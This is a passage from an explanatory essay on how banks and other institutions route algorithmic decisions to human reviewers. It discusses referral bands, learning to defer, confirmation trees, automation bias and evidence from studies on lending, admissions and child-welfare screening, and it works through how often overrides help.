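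Miscalibration does the most harm outside the band, where no person reviews the cases. If a model predicts a 4% default rate for a group of applicants and 12% of them default, the bank approves them and discovers the error when the payments stop. If the model predicts 75% for another group whose true rate is 40%, the bank refuses them and, because of selective labels, never discovers the error.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, acknowledges the problem of selective labels but still scores 264 rejected applicants with the existing model. None came out as low risk. This result mainly shows that the model's scores are consistent with the earlier lending decisions that shaped its training data, though the study treats it as evidence that the rejections were well founded and that the scorecard will work for new kinds of applicants.

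*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two reasons for withholding a prediction. One is ambiguity, where people with the same data have different outcomes or the model is too simple to capture the pattern. The other is novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A model can be badly wrong about a novel case and still produce an extreme score. If an applicant has just moved from abroad and has an empty credit record, the model may treat her like a local who has never paid a bill and give her a 90% risk of default. A referral band wouldn't catch this, but a separate check of how far an applicant is from the training data could. It would also catch a broken data feed that gives everyone an income of zero.

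Neither check solves the translator's problem, which is that the form has no question about parental leave. Suppose 100 freelancers have the same four-month dip in income. Twenty-five were on leave and have a 6% risk, while 75 are losing clients and have a 14% risk. The average is 12%, so a model that gives them all 12% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is too high for those who were on leave and too low for the rest. These files aren't novel either, because the bank has seen many freelancers with a similar dip.

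One more question on the form would separate the two groups, but more training data would not, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain for missing features in general. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats asking for more information as part of the routing. In its example, a bank that screens transactions for fraud chooses between two models and can also buy a customer's transaction history or a report on the device. The bank pays for this information only if it is likely to improve the decision. A lender could likewise ask every freelancer with a sudden dip to explain it, and send an officer only the answers that need judgement.

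### Learning where the reviewer does better

A referral band uses what the bank knows about the model, while learning to defer also uses what the bank knows about the reviewer. Developers train one component to make predictions and another to choose whether the model or a person should decide each case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 worked out how to train the two components together.

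Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of salaried applicants and 20% of freelancers, while loan officers are wrong about 12% and 14%. The bank should leave the salaried applicants to the model and refer the freelancers to officers. If officers were wrong about 25% of freelancers, the bank should leave both groups to the model, even though the model is less reliable for freelancers. A rule based only on the model's confidence would refer the freelancers in both cases.

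To estimate these error rates, the bank needs cases for which it has the model's prediction, the officer's own decision and the true outcome, but it has no outcome for anyone it refused. It could ask officers to judge old files of borrowers whose repayment it knows, but those borrowers all passed an earlier review, and the officers couldn't phone them to ask about parental leave. The bank can get the missing outcomes by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. If it makes 100 such loans at a 25% risk of default, it can expect to lose €100,000 on 25 defaults and earn €60,000 on the rest, a net cost of about €40,000. A large lender can afford that, but a university running the same experiment would have to give scarce places to applicants it would normally reject.

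Error rates also vary from person to person. *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) gives an example in which a college's model withholds its prediction on an applicant, and two admissions officers receive the same profile. One admits her and the other rejects her. A system trained on the average officer would treat the two as interchangeable. Measuring each officer's error rate takes many more cases, and the results become outdated when an officer leaves or improves. Some research aims to reduce the number of cases needed. For example, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to learn from only a few decisions per expert.

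Handing over the whole case can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a patient with one of four conditions, where the right answer depends on two facts. The model has one fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and a doctor can learn the other by talking to the patient. If all four conditions are equally common, the model and the doctor are each right half the time, and choosing which of them decides never improves on that. Someone with both facts is always right. The translator's case has the same structure, because the model has her payment history and the officer can find out about the leave. This is a reason to show the officer what the model has found, though he might then follow it too closely.

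Someone also has to decide which cases the model should be good at. If officers handle the freelancers, the developers can concentrate on salaried applicants, even if that makes the model less accurate overall. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this for the opposite handover, where a person decides whether to give a task to a machine. It shows that the most accurate machine can lead to far worse joint decisions than one designed for the cases it will receive. It also proves that finding the best design is computationally hard in general. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes a similar result for learning to defer and concentrates on choosing good thresholds instead. A well-chosen band with a few exceptions is probably the realistic option for most lenders too.

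### Referral by disagreement

A bank can also refer cases without relying on the model's confidence. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a machine judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Virginia Tech's essay scoring works similarly but allows small differences.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive how accurate this is. Suppose each person and the machine are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

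- the first person and the machine are both right: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- the first person is right, the machine is wrong, and the second person is right: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12.8%
- the first person is wrong, the machine is right, and the second person is right: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%

This adds up to 89.6%, the same as a majority vote among three people. The first person and the machine disagree in 32% of cases, so the tree takes 1.32 human judgements per case on average. The majority vote takes 2.32, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

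The remaining errors are of two kinds. In 4% of cases, the first person and the machine agree on the wrong answer and nobody else reviews the case. In another 6.4%, they disagree and the second person picks the wrong answer.

The result is much worse if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues express this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If kappa is 0.5 both between the first person and the machine and between the two people, their formula gives an accuracy of 82.4%, barely better than one person alone. The share of cases in which the first person and the machine agree on a wrong answer triples to 12%. The tree sends only 16% of cases to the second person, so a manager who looks at the workload would think the tree had become more efficient.

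That is a real danger in lending and admissions, because developers often train a model on past human decisions or on the same records that the officer reads. If a credit bureau lists the translator's old debt as unpaid, the officer and the model can easily both reject her. Their mistakes are even more likely to match if the officer sees the model's proposal before he forms his own view.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on two existing datasets on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, and one each on deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. They combined judgements that people had already made separately, so nobody worked in such a team. On all six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on every one.

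None of the datasets involved credit, insurance or admissions. The rearrest data are the closest to lending, since the task was to predict from a short file what a stranger would do over the next two years. The tree had its smallest advantage there, 2.3 points. The human predictions came from 400 people recruited online, not from judges or probation officers, and the machine used only a defendant's age and number of previous crimes.

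An institution that cares only about accuracy would remove the human decision-makers in all six cases. Berger and colleagues argue for keeping them for reasons of law, trust and accountability, and because machines can fail in unexpected ways. The tree also lets the institution adjust the machine to make one kind of mistake rarer. A bank could set it to answer "approve" for everyone, so that an applicant is refused only if two people independently choose to refuse her. This protects applicants but lets through more loans that will default.

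### Three ways to spend the same officers

A bank that wants to protect applicants could simply review every refusal. It could also review the uncertain cases, or a random sample. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications and the model proposes 3,000 refusals. Of these, 150 rest on a mistake that an officer could find. Ninety of those mistakes are among the 1,000 refusals nearest the cut-off, and 60 are among the 2,000 that look clear. The 1,000 approvals nearest the cut-off contain another 40 mistakes. If each review takes 15 minutes, the options compare as follows:

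| Officers review | Files | Hours | Mistaken refusals in those files | Mistaken approvals in those files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposed refusal | 3,000 | 750 | 150 | 0 |
| Uncertain cases on both sides of the cut-off | 2,000 | 500 | 90 | 40 |
| A random tenth of the proposed refusals | 300 | 75 | About 15 | 0 |

Reviewing every refusal is the only option that gives all 150 people a chance. In the EU, it also keeps the bank's refusals from counting as solely automated, if the officers really examine the files. But officers spend most of the extra hours on files where they will find nothing, and no one reviews the bad approvals, which are the expensive mistakes for the bank.

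Reviewing uncertain cases finds more mistakes per hour in this example because I put more mistakes among them. A bank can't assume its own mistakes follow the same pattern. If most come from facts missing from the form, they could occur in any case, including those where the model is confident.

The random sample corrects few decisions but, like an insurer's random holdout, it can show with little extra work whether the bank is reviewing the right cases. A sensible bank would review the uncertain cases and add a random 200 of the 2,000 clear refusals. That takes another 50 hours and would turn up about six mistakes, and only from these could the bank estimate that there are roughly 60 among all the clear refusals.

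### Unequal referrals

Referral rules affect some groups more than others. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants have long credit histories and 2,000 have short ones, as many young people and recent immigrants do. The model's predictions are less certain for the second group, so the bank refers 40% of them (800 people) and only 15% of the first group (1,200 people). People with short histories then make up 20% of applicants but 40% of referrals.

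Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways to handle an uncertain prediction and ask whether they are lawful in the UK, using consumer credit as one of two cases. Under selective abstention, the system hides the prediction and the officer decides without it. Under selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

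They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the estimated risk is 50% and falls to zero as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. Entropy doesn't account for the cost of mistakes. With a threshold of 0.8 bits, for example, the system would flag applicants whose estimated risk is between about 24% and 76%. It would not flag the translator, whose risk is 12%, although the cost calculation would refer her.

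A referral can help an applicant with a short credit history, because an officer may accept evidence that the model can't use, such as years of rent paid on time. It can also harm her, because she waits longer and her result depends more on which officer she gets, while an otherwise similar applicant with a long history gets a quick and consistent answer. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about applicants whom the model would have approved, with some uncertainty, and whom the officer then refuses. Supporters of human review have in mind the opposite case, where an officer approves someone the model would have refused, with some uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often, given the existing evidence on overrides.

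Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The institution can defend the rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think abstention is hard to defend, because it puts some groups through a separate process more often and discards a prediction that might have helped. The institution would have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the model for those groups, use different thresholds for them, or show the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues consider friction legally safer because everyone goes through the same process, but it could fail the same test if officers read a yellow flag as a reason to refuse.

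They say clearly that nobody has established whether friction leads to better decisions. Their advice is also in tension with the hybrid confirmation tree, which works best if the officer judges without the model's information, because friction keeps that information in front of him. Whether the information or his independence matters more depends on whether, without the model, he would lack important facts or would make different mistakes from the model's. In lending, he can usually read the same records as the model, so his independence seems more valuable.

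### Minutes per case

All of these rules depend on referred cases getting a proper review. If a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and refers 20% of them, its officers have 2,000 files to read. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours, which would occupy four officers who each spend 125 hours a month on files.

Now suppose referrals double to 4,000 and the bank hires nobody. This can happen without any extra applications, for example if a recession pushes more applicants into the band. Reviewers now have seven and a half minutes per file. If it takes five minutes to open and read a file, the time left for checking an old debt or calling the applicant falls by three quarters, from ten minutes to two and a half.

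The officers could instead spend 15 minutes on each file and let the queue grow. They would fall behind by 2,000 files a month. After three months, a new applicant would wait about three months for an answer, which amounts to a refusal for someone who needs a deposit within days.

Rushing reviews also makes fewer of them worthwhile. If halving the time halves the labour cost to €20 but doubles the officer's error rate to 10%, the total cost of a review rises from €240 to €420. With G at €800, the band worth reviewing shrinks from 6–70% to 10.5–47.5%. If the bank kept the old band, reviewing applicants outside the new one would cost it more than it saved.

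If the bank can't hire, it should narrow the band openly and keep reviews at 15 minutes. It should give up the cases near the two limits, where a review gains least. It can find them by adding a surcharge to the cost of review and raising it until the referrals fit the available hours. A surcharge of €100 moves the lower limit from 6% to 8.5%. The upper limit falls from 70% to 57.5% if the bank counts only its own loss, and from 88% to 83% if it also counts the applicant's. An applicant with a 60% risk therefore loses her review only if the bank leaves out her loss.

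## Do reviewers notice when the model is wrong?

Spending fifteen minutes on a file helps the applicant only if the officer checks whether the model's proposal is wrong, rather than looking for reasons why it is right. Whether officers do this seems to depend heavily on the setting. Experienced staff with their own information about a case often depart from a bad score, while people who have little besides the score mostly can't tell bad scores from good ones.

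### How automation bias works

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of child welfare workers, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. A commission error means acting on a wrong proposal, such as refusing the translator because of a red light even though her file proves she paid the debt. An omission error means failing to act because the system raised no alarm, such as approving an applicant with forged payslips because the light was green.

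One cause is anchoring. Suppose the loan officer would put the translator's risk at 6% if he read her file without a score. If he sees the model's 12% first, he starts from that number and adjusts it, usually by too little. He might notice the parental leave, lower his estimate to 11%, and still refuse her because the bank's break-even point is 10%.

The proposal also affects how long he keeps looking. Once he has found four months of low income, the refusal makes sense to him, and he has no particular reason to ask the old creditor about the debt. If 95 of 100 proposals are right, a thorough search finds no error 19 times out of 20, so he learns from experience to stop early.

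Time pressure makes this worse. Deliberating very briefly leads people to stay close to the system's suggestion, according to *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, Barot's (2024) literature review for the French data protection authority.

Barot also points out that overriding the system can have bad consequences for the person who decides. In lending, selective labels make those consequences one-sided. Suppose an officer correctly sees that 100 applicants whom the model recommends refusing have a default risk of only 6%. If he overrides all 100 recommendations, about six of the borrowers default, and his name is on each of those loans. If he confirms them all, the bank turns away about 94 people who would have repaid, and nobody finds out. An officer who worries about his job may therefore agree with a recommendation he knows is wrong. This isn't strictly automation bias, since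 he noticed the error, but the applicant is refused either way.

Some of the effect has little to do with machines. In a 2021 experiment that Barot describes, doctors made diagnoses using advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the "AI" advice lower, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse whatever its label. Barot suspects they hadn't formed their own view before reading it. A note from a senior colleague at the top of the translator's file could mislead the officer in the same way.

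Average results can hide the effect of wrong recommendations. In another 2021 study in Barot's review, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Those who saw a model's recommendations did about as well overall as those who didn't, but did worse than them when the recommendation was wrong.

People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to dismiss a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit, where someone could in principle establish the right answer, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of behaviour, such as which students will do well in an MBA course.

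A loan review involves both tasks, because the officer has to establish whether the translator still owes the old debt and predict whether she will repay a new loan. He could therefore trust the false entry too much and the model's forecast too little. That would be unfortunate, because he can check only the entry.

### Two scores for the same applicant

The best field evidence on how much a displayed score sways experts comes from admissions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 19,545 applications at a highly selective US university during the 2021–22 cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and applications were rising, so it wanted a signal to help officers decide where to focus.

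Deliberately giving officers a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical, so Lee and colleagues used the fact that two equally good models can disagree about the same person. They built two models with the same method and the same kinds of information, but trained one on a single year of past admissions decisions and the other on two years. In tests on pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant from an earlier cycle, the models ranked the admitted applicant higher about 87% and 88% of the time.

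Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission and turned it into a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the top tenth. The scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. Officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it. Everything else in the application stayed the same.

This design measures the officers' algorithmic sensitivity, which is the average of

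Y(higher score) − Y(lower score),

where Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. If it would admit 40% of a group with the higher scores on display and 30% with the lower ones, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one applicant, but because chance determined which score appeared, the two halves of the group are comparable.

These are the results for the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed:

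| Which model gave the higher score | Applicants | Admission rate, higher score displayed | Admission rate, lower score displayed | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one-year model | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| The two-year model | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

The pooled estimate of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference would have been much larger if the officers had mechanically followed the score. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

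That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. With a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative effect to an increase of about 1.1 points. The university admitted only 5.44% of all applicants, and about 4% of those on whom the models disagreed. On a base of 4%, a 1.1-point increase would make an applicant over a quarter more likely to get in, merely because the university happened to use the more generous model.

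The effect of the displayed score didn't consistently grow with the gap between an applicant's two scores, although it should have if officers relied on the score. When the scores were three points apart, the university admitted 4.0% of the applicants whose higher score was displayed and 1.6% of the others. When they were five points apart, it admitted 0.4% of those whose higher score was displayed and 4.7% of the others, though only 462 applicants had a five-point gap.

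These percentages combine the admission rates that Lee and colleagues report for each distance. In their breakdown for the one-year model, the signs of the differences are the reverse of what the rates imply, which hides that both groups with a three-point gap moved in the direction of the score. It would be odd for officers to follow a three-point gap and go against a five-point one, so chance may explain both results. But the three-point result is large enough to be worth testing again.

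### What the experiment leaves open

A sensitivity near zero can mean that officers gave the score little weight, or that they used it but rightly disregarded differences of a point or two. Lee and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. The two would have different consequences if the score were badly wrong. Officers who ignore the score avoid its mistakes but get no benefit when it is right.

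Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered to the decisions. This is weak evidence because both models had learned to predict the university's decisions from much of the material that officers read. The rates would have risen with the score even if no officer had looked at it.

More importantly for co-decision, neither score was known to be wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often officers catch a model's errors. It tested whether officers resist an arbitrary difference between two reasonable forecasts. If both models had underrated applicants from rural schools, the officers could have had zero sensitivity to that difference and still underrated the same applicants.

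The score was also meant to direct officers' attention. It didn't recommend an outcome, and the university didn't use it as a threshold at any stage. An admissions officer could admit an applicant who scored a 4 without overruling anything, whereas a loan officer who disagrees with a recommendation to "refuse" has to visibly overrule it.

The models disagreed most about applicants with middling scores, and this may be where scores matter least to staff. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but considered extreme ones. Lee and colleagues did check 3,561 applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10, and the average effect among them was only about half a percentage point in size.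 Still, a bank that sends only middling cases to its officers might see them ignore the score and wrongly conclude that they would also question a predicted 90% risk of default.

### Professionals who ignored the advice and absorbed its bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 banking or human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The fieldwork took place in 2023, so this counts as earlier evidence even though the full report came out in 2025.

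The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had played a game. In the lending version, each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and could then return as much as they liked. The bankers saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to lend to. Their pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

Some of the professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which model they had, and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

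Participants did not follow either model very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the project, concluded that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

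The biased grades still affected participants' choices. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. A manager who looked only at how often staff disagreed with the system would have seen plenty of independence and missed the model's bias in the outcomes.

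This can happen because a small influence adds up when it always favours the same group. Suppose a grade changes five choices in every 100, always in favour of men. Over 10,000 choices between a man and a woman, that moves 500 loans from women to men. The reviewers' other disagreements don't cancel this out if they favour neither group overall.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers often go along with a model's bias if it fits the organisation's norms. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. A loan officer who never learns this has little chance to find out which of the model's proposals to distrust.

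The setting was still very unlike a bank. The professionals played for a few euros, chose between two people instead of deciding one person's case, and saw only the six facts that the generic model used. They couldn't phone anyone or open another record, which an officer would have to do to discover that a debt had been settled.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

A reviewer who wants to be selective needs to know when to trust the model's proposal. Earlier evidence from lay participants is discouraging. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked people on the online platform Mechanical Turk to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan or whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Participants saw a model's risk assessment in several forms. To compare predictions with true outcomes, the researchers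 used only defendants whom a court had released, 47,141 in their cleaned dataset. Selective labels impose the same restriction on a bank.

Almost every way of presenting the model's assessment made people's predictions more accurate. But in both tasks, however the assessment was presented, people could not judge their own accuracy or the model's. They relied on the model no more when it performed well than when it performed badly, and they showed racial bias in how they used it. The model helped them on average because it was usually right, but they were poor at noticing when it was wrong.

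A score can also change what people think the decision is about. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 lay participants make simulated government decisions. Seeing a risk assessment led participants to give risk more weight, at the expense of other goals. This can happen even when the score is perfectly accurate, so a check for wrong scores would not detect it. For example, a loan officer in a public home-repair scheme who sees a score such as "12% risk of default" at the top of every file may start refusing people the scheme was meant to help.

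In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova report a more worrying result from an online experiment with 292 people. Those who monitored an algorithm's predictions could adjust them, but were less likely to do so when the predictions were least accurate. To recognize that a prediction is far off, a monitor must already have a rough idea of the answer, and someone who starts from the algorithm's number may not have one.

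More recent experiments on hiring mostly find that people follow biased advice without noticing the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with recommendations that imitated the racial biases of AI systems, including language models. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or unbiased recommendations, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were biased.

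Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found something similar for gender. Their 294 participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the two candidates were comparably qualified, and few showed awareness of its bias. When participants later decided alone, their choices still leaned in the same direction as the AI's, unless its recommendations had come with explanations of what would have changed them. With those explanations, participants leaned the other way, which is also a poor outcome.

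Both experiments used candidates of similar merit, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker. Participants could follow it without passing over a better candidate, and only someone who compared many choices could have seen the pattern. The participants also weren't recruiters who would have to work with the person they picked. The results are suggestive at most about loan officers, but they do show that the problem hasn't gone away with newer systems.

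### Clerks in Poland and call workers in Pittsburgh

Two public services used scoring systems for real decisions, with very different results. Both cases are earlier, but they involved actual staff and people who had something to lose.

In 2014, Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked questions, the software turned the answers into a profile, and the clerk could change it. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that investigated the system, clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. It reported that their reasons for not doing so more often included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the system's legal basis.

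A rate of 0.58% is hard to reconcile with careful review, but it doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. If only one in 100 was wrong, the clerks could have caught more than half of the errors. The rate would also exclude any case where a clerk steered the answers to get the profile he wanted, much as some German bank advisers bypass the form. The figure is still worrying because the reported reasons for agreeing had little to do with the merits of the case.

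In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home was 18 or more, the system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

The county then discovered that a fault had distorted some of the scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the system had calculated some families' risk without part of their history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their analysis covers 11,802 calls on which workers had a real choice.

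The workers had been taking the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among calls the corrected system would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Call workers were also less inclined to follow a wrong score. They investigated 66% of all calls that the system marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The contrast was sharper when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers had apparently noticed a real difference. Chouldechova and her colleagues (2022), who later analyzed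 the same fault, call such decisions corrective overrides.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers clearly made up for risk scores that were too low, but found no comparable pattern for scores that were too high, except in the top range. Investigating is the cautious choice at a hotline, so staff corrected the tool most readily when the correction made them more careful. The cautious choice for a bank is to refuse. If loan officers behave similarly, they will be better at stopping a bad loan that the model rates too favorably than at approving a good applicant whom it rates too harshly.

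The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have calculated with correct data, so it measured whether workers made up for a data fault. Such a fault is similar to the translator's settled debt. The study is weaker evidence about cases where the data are right but the model misinterprets them, as with her parental leave.

### What separates these settings

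The studies differ in so many ways at once that no single factor can explain the results.

| Study | Who decided | What they had besides the model's output | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Essays, recommendation letters, knowledge of schools | Little response to which plausible score appeared |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Banking and HR professionals | The same few facts the model used | Weak adherence, but the model's bias carried over |
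| Green and Chen | Lay people online | A short profile | Better predictions, but no extra trust in the model when it was right |
| Polish profiling | Job centre clerks | Contact with the unemployed person | Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers | The call itself and the county's full records | More departures from wrong scores |

Access to other information seems to be the most important difference. The hotline workers could hear the caller and see the family's correct history in another system, so they didn't have to suspect a fault in the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the result. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no information that the model lacked, and people can't identify which of two grades is mistaken through general scepticism alone.

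To notice an error, a reviewer still needs information that visibly conflicts with the proposal. In a field experiment in lending, discussed in an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), evaluators' overrides were valuable mainly when they had detected the algorithm contradicting itself. Being more sceptical in general did not help them. An officer might notice such a contradiction if the model rated the translator a poor payer while the screen listed two years of punctual payments. Her four months of low income contradict nothing, so the officer would have to ask her about them to find out that the model is wrong about them.

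Expertise matters partly because it lets people use that extra information. The hotline workers had learned to screen calls before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. Banks should ask the same question, because an officer who has never assessed a file without a traffic light may not know what he would have thought on his own. But a professional background isn't enough. The bankers in Germany and Italy absorbed the bias of a model even though they mostly disregarded it.

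The default outcome probably explains part of the contrast between the admissions officers and the Polish clerks. The officers had to reach a decision whatever the score was, while a clerk who did nothing accepted the profile. It can't explain all of it, because the hotline workers dropped about a third of the calls marked as mandatory even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. They evidently thought asking was worth the trouble, and perhaps expected the supervisor to listen.

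Reviewers may be more likely to look for a model's mistakes when they have to answer for the outcome than when they have to justify each disagreement with the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found social accountability reduces automation bias. A hotline worker who wrongly dismisses a call may have to explain why a child came to harm, and having followed the score would be a poor excuse. The Polish clerks reportedly worried about having to explain why they had changed a profile, which would give them a reason not to find mistakes.

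Workload limits how well reviewers can catch the model's errors. The clerks said they lacked time, while De-Arteaga and colleagues list having time to inspect the underlying records as one likely reason for the workers' success. The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study were also under pressure, with more applications and fewer test scores to go by, but the displayed score hardly influenced them. They may have already read enough of each application to form a view, or they may have been too busy to look at the score.

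The lending experiment that ASU News describes varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's key explanatory signals, which is only one of these conditions. How much each condition matters is still a matter of judgement. The best guess is that an experienced officer with access to the translator's bank statements would find the settled debt if he has time to look and won't suffer for approving her. He would be less likely to discover the parental leave, because her low income is real and the model's explanation for it sounds reasonable.

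## Do decisions improve when people overrule the model?

A loan officer improves a decision when he finds that an applicant has settled a debt and approves the loan the model had refused. But he may also refuse someone the model had rightly approved. Whether his review helps overall depends on how often he does each.

Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of right proposals that reviewers spoil by overriding them. Review removes errors in a share ec of all cases and adds errors in a share (1 − e)f, so decisions improve only if

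ec > (1 − e)f.

Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong, and reviewers correct 40% of those but spoil 3% of the right ones. In 10,000 cases, this happens:

| Model's proposal | Cases | Overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Right | 9,500 | 285 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 485 | 585 |

The reviewers override only 4.85% of proposals, yet the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. They are 13 times as likely to override a wrong proposal as a right one, but there are 19 right proposals for every wrong one, so most of their overrides are mistakes. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, and here only 41% are.

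Reviewers find it harder to improve on a more accurate model. If they correct 40% of the model's errors, they can wrongly overturn up to 10% of its correct proposals without making decisions worse overall when the model is wrong in 20% of cases. That limit falls to 2.1% when the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and to 0.8% when it is wrong in 2%. If a bank improves its model but its officers keep reviewing the same way, their review may start to do harm.

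The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't in lending. If the bank earns €1,000 on a good loan and loses €9,000 on a default, an officer must be right more than 90% of the time when turning refusals into approvals, but only more than 10% of the time when turning approvals into refusals. If the bank also counts a €2,000 loss to the applicant for each wrong refusal, these thresholds become 75% and 25%.

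### Approving below the cut-off and refusing above it

Lenders have long treated two kinds of override separately. If a higher credit score means lower risk, a low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses one who scored above it.

A bank can check its low-side overrides (approvals of applicants the model would reject) against repayment. Suppose the bank breaks even at a 10% default rate, and its officers approve 100 applicants to whom the model gave a 14% risk of default. If 14 of them default, the officers chose no better than chance and the bank loses money on the loans. If only five default, the officers probably found people whose risk the model had overestimated, though with so few loans the true default rate could still be about 11%.

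High-side overrides, in which an officer refuses an applicant the model would have approved, leave no record of whether the applicant would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem. A manager who studies the bank's files will therefore see only the mistakes officers made by approving people. She might conclude that officers should be free to overrule the model to refuse applicants but not to approve them, and the files would contain no evidence against that conclusion.

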